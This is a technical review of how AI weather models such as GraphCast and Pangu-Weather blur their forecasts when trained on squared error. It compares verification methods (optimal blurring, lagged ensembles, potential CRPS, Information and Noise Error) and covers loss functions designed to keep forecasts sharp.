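Taking logarithms makes the score sensitive to fine detail, because halving the power at one wavelength has the same effect whether that wavelength holds much of the map's variance or hardly any. Activity, by contrast, mostly reflects the large weather systems. Like any measure based only on spectra, the score does not measure where features are.

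Across the lead times tested, the network's maps were blurrier than the raw GFS maps for every variable shown except geopotential height. For height, the correction brought the spectrum closer to that of the analysis, which Agrawal and colleagues call super-resolution. The added detail may have been in the wrong places. Height maps are very smooth, so a little extra variance at short wavelengths can change the log spectrum considerably without affecting RMSE or ACC.

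In *WeatherMesh-3*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2025) later used a simpler measure based on the power at a wavelength of 500 km, roughly the size of a hurricane. They plotted it against RMSE for their own AI model and for averages of 1 to 51 ECMWF ensemble members. The ensemble averages are a useful reference for other models because they show how much accuracy a forecaster can gain by accepting a given amount of blur.

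### Early evidence from AI weather models

An AI weather model replaces the physical equations with a neural network. Developers usually train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead. They reach longer lead times by feeding its output back in as the next input. A model trained on MSE learns to forecast a conditional mean, as a post-processing network does. Rasp and colleagues therefore consider a physical model with state-of-the-art post-processing a fairer baseline than a raw one.

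Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physical model from the same initial conditions. In winter 2022/23, the two had similar RMSE beyond day 3 and similar activity. The comparison of upper-air fields used a 1.5° grid, with points up to about 170 km apart, which removes much of the detail a finer grid would show.

Pangu-Weather also did not become noticeably smoother as lead time increased, probably because its developers trained it on single steps of at most 24 hours. The weather is fairly predictable over such steps, so training did little to encourage the heavy damping that minimises RMSE a week ahead. The ensemble mean, which had the lowest RMSE, lost activity steadily.

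The missing detail hurt forecasts of tropical cyclones. Pangu-Weather's position errors were similar to the physical model's, but its storms were clearly too weak, with central pressures too high and maximum winds too low. Its coarser grid explains only part of this, because an older version of the physical model with a similar grid predicted intensity better. Smoothness did less harm to forecasts of summer heat in Europe, which covers large areas. After adjusting for each model's own climate, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather distinguished hot days from other days better than the physical model did.

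Rasp and colleagues compared power spectra for several AI models and a physical model in the middle latitudes. For humidity, wind and rain, the AI models lost much of their small-scale variability between six hours and three days ahead, and most changed little after that. They link this pattern to training, which typically covered forecasts of one to three days. The physical model's spectrum hardly changed with lead time.

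Geopotential height was again an exception, with more small-scale power in the AI forecasts at longer lead times. Some of this power was an artefact in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI model. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) found spurious peaks at wavelengths near 100 km and attributed them to the way the model converts data between two grids. This is another reason not to treat extra fine detail in height maps as an improvement.

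The rain results in Rasp and colleagues' benchmark also show the effects of averaging, without using spectra. One score classes each day as dry, light rain or heavy rain, and meteorologists designed it to discourage smooth forecasts. ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast did best on this score, and blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean did worse. Scoring the same rain forecasts by RMSE reversed the order.

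GraphCast increasingly underestimated wind speed at longer lead times, although its west–east and south–north wind components did not show this bias. Averaging over possible outcomes can cause this bias. If a wind of 10 m/s is equally likely to blow from the west or from the south, the average of each component is 5 m/s. Together, these averages give a speed of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}=7.1$ m/s, although the wind will blow at 10 m/s in either case. Pangu-Weather did not have this bias, which fits its shorter training steps.

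*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) still lists smoothing as a known feature of models trained on MSE. ECMWF has also pointed out that smoothing makes ensembles less reliable, because smoother members differ less from each other and the spread becomes too small.

### GraphCast and optimal blurring

GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the two most recent states, on a 0.25° grid. Lam and colleagues trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, first to minimize MSE over single steps and eventually over sequences of 12 steps, or three days. They compared its forecasts for 2018 with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of these 1,380 targets.

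Because GraphCast's forecasts were blurred and HRES's were not, Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast would still beat HRES if both models' forecasts were blurred optimally. They split each map into waves on a sphere, as Lorenz had done. For each variable, height and lead time, they multiplied all waves of the same length by one weight, choosing the weights that minimised the MSE on 2017 data. They applied these weights to the 2018 forecasts.

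If $f_{l,m}$ and $o_{l,m}$ are the forecast and observed coefficients of the waves with length index $l$, the best weight is an ordinary regression slope:

$$b_l=\frac{\sum f_{l,m}\,o_{l,m}}{\sum f_{l,m}^2}=\rho_l\sqrt{\frac{P_{o,l}}{P_{f,l}}}.$$

The sums run over all forecasts and all waves of that length, $P_{f,l}$ and $P_{o,l}$ are the forecast and observed power, and $\rho_l$ is the coherence between them. Optimal blurring is therefore a linear correction with a separate slope for each wavelength. With the ideal weight, the remaining MSE at each wavelength is $(1-\rho_l^2)P_{o,l}$, which no longer depends on how active the original forecast was.

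HRES generally needed more blurring than GraphCast, which had already blurred its own forecasts somewhat. At longer lead times, the best filters were stronger and acted most on longer waves. Blurring both models generally narrowed the gap between them but rarely changed which one was better. After blurring, GraphCast won on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets, about 32 fewer than before. This count understates the effect of blurring, because a much smaller lead still counts as a win.

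At lead times of two days or more, GraphCast had less error than HRES at all wavelengths, not just short ones, for most variables, though temperature near the ground was a notable exception. At 12 to 24 hours, HRES was better for several variables at wavelengths between about 200 and 2,000 km.

The test rules out the simplest explanation, that GraphCast scored better only because it had learned a fixed blur for each lead time. It does not rule out selective damping. In the earlier example with settled and unsettled weather, the best single weight lowers the raw forecast's MSE from 0.80 to 0.64, while damping by situation lowers it to 0.55, so a network that only damped by situation would still score better after optimal blurring.

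HRES might also have gained more from a better filter. Lam and colleagues point out that their filter's weights are the same everywhere, so it also removes predictable detail along coasts and mountains. This made it less effective for temperature near the ground. They also filtered the full fields, whereas filtering only the anomalies would have left the permanent pattern of mountains and coasts intact.

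The ensemble mean is a tougher comparison because its smoothing varies with place, scale and situation. Rasp and colleagues found that the best single-forecast AI models, including GraphCast, had lower RMSE than ECMWF's ensemble mean for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble mean was better. Smoothing alone probably doesn't explain that early lead. However, the AI models in that comparison started from ERA5 data that included observations up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for the physical model. This difference can change GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%. Lam and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing other starting times, but they too scored each model against its own analysis, and the two analyses differ in fine detail.

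Errors in storm tracks depend less on how smooth a forecast is. From 2018 to 2021, GraphCast had a lower median error than HRES in the position of tropical cyclones, and the difference was significant for forecasts between 18 hours and 4.75 days ahead. A blurred forecast could gain an unfair advantage if the tracking program lost the most difficult storms, so Lam and colleagues checked that it missed similar numbers in both models. However, they had adapted the program to GraphCast's coarser grid and took the HRES tracks from an existing archive.

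They also used optimal blurring to examine what GraphCast gained from training on longer sequences. Versions trained on more steps benefited less from extra blurring, and the benefit generally began only beyond the lead time covered in training. So training on longer sequences had taught the model to blur. But even after optimal blurring of every version, those trained on longer sequences had lower RMSE at long lead times, so they had learned something that a fixed filter could not supply. (They had also trained for slightly longer, although the researchers doubted that this mattered much.)

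A developer could therefore get sharper maps by training on fewer steps, but would lose some accuracy at longer lead times for reasons other than the reduced blur. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* later retrained GraphCast with a different loss function instead.

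## Separating real skill from smoothing, 2024 to 2026

Optimal blurring showed that a fixed blur does not explain GraphCast's low errors, but it could not rule out damping that varies with the weather. From 2024, researchers proposed three other ways to compare single-valued forecasts of unequal smoothness. Two of them, lagged ensembles and potential CRPS, turn single forecasts into probability distributions and score those. The third splits the error of the original forecast map into Information Error and Noise Error. Because these methods treat smoothing differently, they can rank the same models in different orders.

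### Lagged ensembles

A model that starts a new forecast every 12 hours produces many forecasts for the same moment. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, treated nine such forecasts as an ensemble and scored it by CRPS. The central member sets the nominal lead time, and the others start up to two days earlier or later, so a nominal five-day ensemble contains forecasts made three to seven days ahead. Forecasters couldn't issue this ensemble in real time, because some members start after the central one, but they can build it from archived forecasts. The method also treats every model the same way and requires no choices about how to perturb the starting state.

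CRPS reveals damping here because damped members also differ less from each other. An idealised ensemble might have interchangeable members, each with realistic activity and a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. With normal distributions, each member then has an RMSE of 0.89 and the ensemble has a spread of 0.63. The average distance to the outcome is 0.714 and the credit for spread is 0.357, so the CRPS is $0.714-0.357=0.357$. Multiplying every member by 0.6 lowers the RMSE by 11%, to 0.80, but also lowers the spread to 0.38. The CRPS therefore rises by 19%, to $0.638-0.214=0.424$.

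Brenowitz and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physical model on forecasts from January to October 2018. Both AI models had lower RMSE than the physical model on single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. When the nine-forecast ensembles were scored with CRPS, the three models were nearly tied, and Pangu-Weather had the best score for 500 hPa height at many lead times. GraphCast's ensemble had less spread for a given error than the others. Averaging an ensemble removes much of the unpredictable detail in its forecasts, so a model whose single forecasts already lack that detail gains less from averaging.

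They suspected that training GraphCast on sequences of up to three days had reduced its ensemble spread. To test this, they trained another AI model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, on single six-hour steps and then on sequences of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. For temperature at 850 hPa, longer sequences significantly lowered the RMSE of single forecasts. CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less, because the spread fell with each extension. Versions of the network with higher internal resolution, which compressed their input less, had more spread, but their skill did not improve significantly.

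Multi-step training may not always have this effect. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* applied the same nine-member test to GraphCast models retrained with a different loss function. At longer lead times, the versions trained on one step and on twelve steps had similar ratios of spread to error for most variables.

The method's main weakness is that the members are not interchangeable, since a three-day forecast is usually better than a seven-day one. For the physical model, the lagged ensemble's CRPS followed that of ECMWF's operational ensemble well from day to day, but was better on average because some members had shorter lead times. A spread equal to the error therefore doesn't have its usual meaning, and Brenowitz and colleagues only compared how dispersive the ensembles were relative to each other.

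### Potential CRPS

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, avoided mixing lead times. They turned each single value into a distribution by looking at what followed similar values from the same model. The technique is isotonic distributional regression, which Henzi and colleagues published in 2021. It works as follows for one place and lead time:

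1. Sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest.
2. Choose a threshold, and mark each case 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 if not.
3. A higher forecast should never make a low outcome more likely, so the marks should not increase along the list. Where they do, pool neighbouring cases and give each the average mark, until no increases remain.
4. Repeat this for every threshold. Together, the averages give each case a full distribution.
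5. Score each distribution against its outcome by CRPS, and average the scores. The result is the potential CRPS.

Here are four made-up temperature forecasts with a threshold of 3°C.

| Forecast (°C) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (°C) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability after pooling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The marks increase between the second and third cases, so the method pools these two. No other threshold requires pooling. Forecasts of 4°C and 6°C both become an even chance of 3°C or 5°C, while 2°C becomes 1°C with certainty and 8°C becomes 7°C with certainty. The potential CRPS is 0.25°C, against a mean absolute error of 1.5°C for the raw forecasts and a CRPS of 1.25°C for climatology. The method produces the two absurdly certain forecasts because it fits and scores the same four cases. Gneiting and colleagues used 732 cases at each place, which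 makes this problem much smaller but does not remove it.

In general, if the sorted cases have different forecasts and outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the probability that case $j$ ends at or below $z$ is

$$\hat F_j(z)=\min_{k\le j}\;\max_{l\ge j}\;\frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l}\mathbf 1\{y_i\le z\}.$$

No other set of distributions that respects the order of the forecasts has a lower average CRPS on these cases. The potential CRPS depends on the forecast values only through their order, so a forecaster can damp them, inflate them, add a constant or apply any other increasing transformation without changing it. In the $r=0.6$ example, the damped forecast had a CRPS of 0.638 and the forecast with realistic activity had a CRPS of 0.714. With enough cases, both have a potential CRPS of 0.451, the score of the calibrated distribution.

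Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated cases. In each case, a weather state between 0 and 10 determined a lopsided distribution, and they drew the outcome from it. Four forecasters all knew the state but reported different numbers. The quantile loss in the table is lowest on average for a forecast of the 90th percentile.

| Number reported | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss | Correlation | Potential CRPS |
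|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 0.641 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 0.648 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 0.648 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 0.647 | 3.52 |

The forecaster who reported the matching quantity does best on each of the first three scores, although all four forecasters have the same information. Even correlation varies slightly between them, because only linear transformations leave it unchanged.

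They then applied the measure to surface pressure, temperature and wind speed in WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020, one to ten days ahead. Three models started from ECMWF's operational analyses, which also served as the truth. GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than both Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physical model for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than the physical model for pressure and wind speed but worse for temperature.

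The potential CRPS of ECMWF's single physical forecast was also close to the actual CRPS of its operational ensemble, though a little better one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days. At long lead times, an ensemble can show which situations are predictable, unlike a distribution built from one number.

### Why potential CRPS can still reward smoothing

Potential CRPS removes the benefit of uniform damping, but not of deleting noise. In the earlier two-scale example, deleting the unpredictable small scales raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.716. For normal distributions, the potential CRPS is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/\sqrt\pi$ times the observed standard deviation, so it falls from 0.434 to 0.394. The value at each place is a better guide to the outcome there because it no longer includes the noise, even though the deletion adds no information to the map.

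An ensemble mean benefits even more. The next table uses the earlier idealised ensemble, with a member correlation of 0.6, to compare a model that produces realistic members with one that has learned to produce their mean. For simplicity, the members of the second model's lagged ensemble are identical.

| Model output | Potential CRPS | CRPS of lagged ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic member | 0.451 | 0.357 |
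| Mean of all members | 0.357 | 0.505 |

Potential CRPS favours the smooth model, while the lagged ensemble favours the realistic one. Both results are reasonable, because a user who receives one number per place is better off with the smooth model, whereas a service building an ensemble needs realistic members. This difference between the tests may help explain why GraphCast led Pangu-Weather on potential CRPS but not in the lagged ensembles, although the two studies also used different variables and years.

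*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) found a related effect in rain forecasts. It treated the values at neighbouring grid points as ensemble members and used a variant of potential CRPS to measure how well they distinguished between outcomes. Larger neighbourhoods scored better. A neural network that can use neighbouring points may therefore have a better potential CRPS than a linear correction that cannot, merely because the network pools those points.

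### Information Error and Noise Error

Bonavita and Geer returned to the triangle formed by climatology, the forecast and the truth. They draw a perpendicular from the forecast corner to the line from climatology through the truth. The distance along this line from climatology to the foot of the perpendicular is $r\,s_f$, which they call information. The remaining distance to the truth is the Information Error, and the perpendicular itself is the Noise Error:

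$$\mathrm{IE}=|s_o-r\,s_f|,\qquad \mathrm{NE}=s_f\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

These two sides meet at a right angle, so for an unbiased forecast Pythagoras' theorem gives $\mathrm{MSE}=\mathrm{IE}^2+\mathrm{NE}^2$. Bonavita and Geer adapted the idea from 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, who used squared quantities. Here are the results for the $r=0.6$ example and a better-informed forecast, with potential CRPS for comparison.

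| Forecast | Information Error | Noise Error | MSE | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0.6$, realistic activity | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.451 |
| $r=0.6$, multiplied by 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.451 |
| $r=0.6$, divided by 0.6 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.451 |
| $r=0.7$, damped to an activity of 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.403 |

Damping reduces noise by more than it increases Information Error, so the MSE falls. The pair can therefore help developers of physical models understand why an RMSE has changed. When ECMWF tested a change to its time-stepping scheme, RMSE fell in the stratosphere, but activity also fell and Information Error rose in places. Bonavita and Geer thought this needed further investigation. Adding data from a satellite instrument, by contrast, lowered both errors and hardly changed activity.

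Bonavita and Geer also compared ECMWF's ensemble mean with its unperturbed forecast for 500 hPa geopotential over the northern hemisphere, from October 2023 to January 2024. Ten days ahead, the ensemble mean had an ACC above 0.7, while the unperturbed forecast had about 0.6. Yet the ensemble mean had less information, 549 m²/s² against 626 m²/s² for the unperturbed forecast. They concluded that the unperturbed forecast had significantly higher fundamental skill.

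This conclusion depends on the size of the anomalies. If the unperturbed forecast has realistic activity and an ACC of exactly 0.6, the observed activity is $626/0.6=1{,}043$. A conditional mean has information $r^2s_o$, which equals 549 when $r$ is 0.725, a value in line with the reported ACC. Dividing the ensemble mean's anomalies by 0.725 would give it realistic activity and raise its information to 757, well above 626, and it would still have less noise than the unperturbed forecast (718 against 835). The ranking reverses, even though anyone could undo the division and recover the original map.

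Bonavita and Geer equate information with resolution and state that post-processing cannot improve it. But multiplying a forecast by a constant changes its Information Error. In the table, dividing the forecast by 0.6 reduces Information Error to zero while more than doubling the MSE. They doubt that forecasters would exploit this, because excessive activity would probably destroy a model's skill. That may be true of a physical model, but post-processing can increase a forecast's activity with a single multiplication. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes Information Error more cautiously, as a penalty for too little or too much amplitude in the direction of the true anomaly.

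Another problem with using information to judge an ensemble mean is that the mean must have exactly the average information of its members. This is because information is the covariance of forecast and outcome divided by $s_o$, and the covariance of an average is the average of the covariances. Bonavita and Geer found nearly equal information in the mean and the members they examined, but this does not show whether averaging helped, because any benefit can appear only in Noise Error.

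In *Potential root mean square error skill score*, Mayer and Yang (2024) propose a simpler remedy for unequal damping, comparing the RMSE each forecast would have after ideal linear rescaling. They examined 32,400 sets of day-ahead solar power forecasts. The set with the lowest RMSE had a skill score of 36.1%, against 33.7% for the set with the lowest mean absolute error. After rescaling, the scores would be 36.4% and 36.1%, so most of the difference came from calibration. Like potential CRPS, this score still favours a forecast that has lost its noisy details.

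Inoue and Kawabata used Bonavita and Geer's measures to compare linear and non-linear post-processing. When applied to the same Japanese global model, the neural network and the regression-based Kalman filter kept about the same amount of information, but the network removed more noise. Inoue and Kawabata took this as evidence that the network was reducing real error rather than smoothing excessively.

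Uniform damping would have lowered information and noise by the same percentage, so the numbers rule it out, but they are still consistent with selective smoothing. Deleting the small scales in the two-scale example leaves Information Error at 0.36 and lowers Noise Error from 0.77 to 0.62, the same pattern as in Japan. Correcting permanent terrain errors would also reduce noise, because Inoue and Kawabata subtracted the observed climatology from both fields. Their spatial scores are better evidence against blurring. For the whole ensemble, a score that compares temperature differences between pairs of points improved by about 75%, though some of this probably came from permanent terrain effects.

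### The disagreement over surface weather

For 500 hPa height, Bonavita and Geer found that GraphCast was ahead of ECMWF's physical model by about 12 hours of lead time in both RMSE and Information Error. Near the surface, they found that the physical model had equal or better Information Error for temperature, wind and pressure, and attributed much of GraphCast's advantage in RMSE and ACC to reduced activity. This seems to contradict the potential CRPS results, but the two studies differ in several ways.

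| | Gneiting and colleagues | Bonavita and Geer |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 | March 2024 to February 2025 |
| Unit of comparison | Each place over the year | Each map, averaged over forecasts |
| Bias removed | At each place | Average over each region |
| Wind | Speed | West–east and south–north components |
| Low activity | No penalty | Raises the error |

The effect in the last row could produce the disagreement by itself. A damped forecast with $r=0.7$ has a higher Information Error than an undamped one with $r=0.6$ (0.51 against 0.40), but a better potential CRPS (0.403 against 0.451). GraphCast's forecasts could therefore contain more usable information about surface weather and still have the higher Information Error. Permanent local errors also matter, because potential CRPS removes them and the other measures include them.

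GraphCast's training data could also have favoured it in the 2020 comparison. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, note that its developers fine-tuned the operational version on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. Another version, trained on ERA5 data up to 2019, avoids this overlap and still generally beat the physical model for pressure and wind speed, whichever analysis served as the truth. For temperature, the ranking depended on the analysis. But this version started from ERA5 analyses, which use some later observations, so its comparison with the physical model isn't entirely fair either.

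In parallel work using data from 2022, after the fine-tuning period, Biegert and colleagues compared GraphCast, two other AI models and ECMWF's physical model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, starting all four from the same analyses. The physical model did best when they scored only occasions when a record fell, but that test favours any model that predicts records often, because it ignores false alarms. They also used a version of potential CRPS that covers all occasions but counts only the probabilities of extreme values. On that score, the physical model was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead at longer ones. They attribute the changes in ranking mainly to calibration, not to the ability to distinguish outcomes.

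The evidence for GraphCast's advantage is therefore fairly good for surface pressure and wind speed in 2020, and weaker for temperature. Bonavita and Geer's results don't refute it, because they mix information with activity. But they do show that the anomalies in GraphCast's surface maps are too weak unless the maps are recalibrated. To settle the question, researchers would need to calculate both measures for the same recent forecasts, after correcting each model's local biases and rescaling its anomalies.

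### How to compare a linear and a non-linear post-processor

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these methods. It first tests which correction gives better probabilities at each place, then checks whether a difference in smoothing could explain the result.

1. **Use the same data.** Give both methods the same predictors, training years, test years and observations. Let the linear method have separate coefficients for each station or scale if the network can learn such differences. Keep the test years out of every stage of training, including fine-tuning.

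2. **Convert both outputs to distributions in the same way.** For single values, fit isotonic distributional regression separately to each method's forecasts. Use years that neither method trained on, because a network's errors on its own training data are usually too small and would produce overconfident distributions. If the methods already issue distributions, score these as well, since the conversion discards anything they state about uncertainty.

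3. **Compare CRPS on the test years.** Potential CRPS uses the outcomes twice, once to build the distributions and once to score them, so it is too optimistic. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. For the most extreme 1% of values, the scores of Pangu-Weather and the physical model both worsened by more than the difference between them, although their ranking was largely the same. One day ahead, the scores for extreme pressure were about six times as high as before. To test whether a difference is significant, Gneiting and colleagues divide the daily score differences into blocks, reverse the sign of randomly chosen blocks 1,000 times, and check how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. The blocks are needed because successive forecasts tend to share errors.

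4. **Check calibration.** Plot the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome, with fine bins as well as coarse ones. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that these probabilities cluster at simple fractions such as one half and one third, because each is an average over a pooled group. A histogram with 17 bins largely hid the clusters, and one with 100 bins revealed them. Smoothing the distributions removed the spikes and barely changed the CRPS for wind speed (0.4395 m/s against 0.4397), but it introduced other departures from calibration. The unsmoothed method also gives no probability to values outside the range of its training outcomes, so it can't be used to forecast new records.

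5. **Compare interval widths.** If both methods are calibrated, prefer the one with narrower intervals. If the narrower intervals contain too few outcomes, recalibrate both methods on held-back data and compare them again.

6. **Compare the original maps.** Report activity, power and coherence at each scale, because the conversion treats every place separately and can't reveal a blurred map. Then apply the same smoothing step to both methods, tuned for each on the training data, and repeat the CRPS comparison. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) uses a similar rule for changes to weather models. A change counts as more than post-processing only if it still lowers the error when the original and edited models receive the same correction.

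If the network has a lower RMSE than the linear method but about the same CRPS after conversion, it has probably only damped its forecasts more suitably. If its CRPS is lower, but only until both methods receive the same smoothing, it was better at removing noise, which a linear filter could also have done. An advantage that remains after smoothing is stronger evidence that the network uses information the linear method misses, though that information may concern which situations are predictable rather than where the next storm will be.

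## Training for sharp forecasts, and what pointwise scores miss, 2024 to 2026

Developers can train a network in a way that does not reward blurring, instead of correcting for blur when they compare forecasts. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on the measure. If a forecast has been damped to minimize RMSE, raising its activity to a realistic level increases its RMSE unless its correlation with the outcome also improves. An ensemble avoids this trade-off because its members can be sharp while their average stays smooth. But developers often train ensembles on the CRPS at each grid point, which does not measure whether the members look like real weather maps.

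### A loss function without the reward for damping

Christopher Subich and colleagues, at Canada's national weather service, proposed a new loss function in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They started from the earlier identity for the MSE at one wavelength, with forecast power $P_f$, observed power $P_o$ and coherence $\rho$, and split it into two parts:

$$P_f+P_o-2\rho\sqrt{P_fP_o}=\bigl(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\bigr)^2+2\sqrt{P_fP_o}\,(1-\rho).$$

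On the right, the squared term is the error in amplitude, and the other term is the error from waves that do not line up. A network can reduce the alignment error by lowering $P_f$, and the sum is smallest at the damped optimum, $\sqrt{P_f}=\rho\sqrt{P_o}$. Subich and colleagues saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. At a wavelength of about 400 km, the network quickly damped its temperature waves until their relative amplitude matched their coherence, then sharpened them only as coherence rose.

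The adjusted loss replaces $\sqrt{P_fP_o}$ with the larger of the two powers:

$$\bigl(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\bigr)^2+2\max(P_f,P_o)\,(1-\rho).$$

Lowering $P_f$ below $P_o$ now leaves the alignment error unchanged and increases the amplitude error. The table shows both losses for a coherence of 0.6 and an observed power of 1.

| Forecast amplitude | MSE | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
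| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

For any coherence below 1, the adjusted loss is lowest when the forecast has realistic amplitude. In the earlier two-scale example, removing the unpredictable small scales lowers the MSE from 0.72 to 0.52, but damping them almost to nothing raises the adjusted loss from 0.72 to 0.92.

Selective damping can still lower the adjusted loss, because it constrains the total power at each wavelength but not where on the map that power lies. In the earlier map, half the weather is settled and half is unsettled. If both halves contain waves of the same length, a network can multiply the anomalies by 1.34 in the settled half and 0.45 in the unsettled half while keeping total power realistic. Coherence then rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and the adjusted loss falls from 0.80 to 0.66, although the network has only exaggerated the weather in one half and blurred it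 in the other.

### GraphCast retrained

Subich and colleagues fine-tuned an existing version of GraphCast with the adjusted loss, using ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, and tested it on data from 2022. The fine-tuning took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a model of this size from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year.

Subich and colleagues define effective resolution as the wavelength at which a forecast has lost a quarter of its power. This was about 1,250 km for the original model's five-day forecasts. The retrained model smoothed intermediate scales only slightly, and in longer forecasts it had too much power at wavelengths below about 160 km. Subich and colleagues took 160 km as its effective resolution, although this figure reflects too much detail rather than too little.

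They also built lagged ensembles from the forecasts and scored them by CRPS. They gave other copies of GraphCast the same additional training with MSE or mean absolute error, to separate the effect of the new loss from that of extra training. These are the results at a nominal lead time of five days.

| Version | 500 hPa geopotential (m²/s²) | 850 hPa temperature (K) | 700 hPa humidity (g/kg) | 850 hPa west–east wind (m/s) |
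|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| More training, MSE | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| More training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| More training, adjusted loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

The adjusted loss improved the CRPS by 4.6% for geopotential and 5.5% for temperature, but extra training with plain MSE achieved more than half of each gain. Training on absolute error did about as well for these two variables and better for humidity and wind, although the resulting model still blurred fine detail. This is not very surprising, because the CRPS is calculated from absolute differences. A good lagged-ensemble CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model's maps are sharp.

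The evidence from tropical cyclones is clearer. From June to September 2022, the original model's storms were too weak, more so at longer lead times. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the ECMWF analyses, which are themselves somewhat weaker than real storms. Retraining did not change the position errors. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead, but only the retrained one gave it a realistic strength. The retrained model's forecasts of strong winds at North American weather stations were also more realistic.

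Rain forecasts got worse at short lead times and improved only slightly at long ones. Subich and colleagues attribute this to the loss treating each wavelength separately. Rain is often confined to small areas and cannot be negative, so the waves that represent it must combine in particular ways to produce a dry region next to a wet one.

A network's design can also cause blur. According to *Learning to Advect*, ordinary convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values, tend to smear features as they move them across the map. The paper instead uses a layer that copies values from upstream along a learned path. In a simple test, this layer needed only 20 adjustable numbers to move a smooth blob around the globe with its shape intact. A conventional network with about 45,000 failed once the blob had to travel further than its layers could reach. The full weather model built with the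 new layer kept more realistic spectra and activity than several leading AI models, with competitive accuracy.

### How AI models produce ensembles

A single forecast can show only one version of the details the network can't predict. An ensemble model takes random numbers as an extra input and produces a different map for each set.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, produces sharp forecasts by diffusion. During training, a network learns to remove random noise that the developers have added to weather maps. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the recent weather. Its loss at each step is a squared error, so its early guesses resemble a blurred average. As the noise disappears, the partly cleaned map narrows the possible outcomes, and the final map is sharp.

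ECMWF trained its AI ensemble on the CRPS instead. As *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) explains, each member then needs only one run of the network per six-hour step, whereas diffusion needs many. Training can use as few as two members. If they forecast $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the outcome is $y$, the "fair" version of the CRPS, which corrects for the small size of the ensemble, is

$$\tfrac12|x_1-y|+\tfrac12|x_2-y|-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2|.$$

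This formula gives a score of zero whenever $x_1$ equals $y$, no matter where $x_2$ lies. ECMWF prevents this by using a weighted average of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS, which gives less credit for spread.

### Spectra, calibration and extremes in 2026

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) showed that this kind of training now takes little compute. Training on the CRPS took less than three days on one GPU. The ensemble combines three fairly small networks, each of which randomly switches off some of its connections to produce different members. In tests on 2022, the model had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. Its ratio of spread to error averaged 0.99.

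Individual members also kept realistic detail. Their power spectra for three temperature and humidity fields stayed within 2.5% of ERA5's up to ten days ahead. But the grid spacing is 1.5°, so the test covers no waves shorter than about 330 km, and Cheon lists a 31% excess in one part of the results as one of the model's limits. The comparison with ECMWF somewhat favours the AI model because the AI model started from ERA5. Starting it from an operational analysis raised its day 1 CRPS by 9% to 14%.

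The European heatwave of July 2022 shows why individual ensemble members matter. Five days ahead, the ensemble mean for England and northern France was 7.7°C above normal, while the observed temperature was 9.4°C above. The members ranged from 4.1°C to 12.1°C above normal, so the observed value fell within the ensemble's range even though the mean was too cool.

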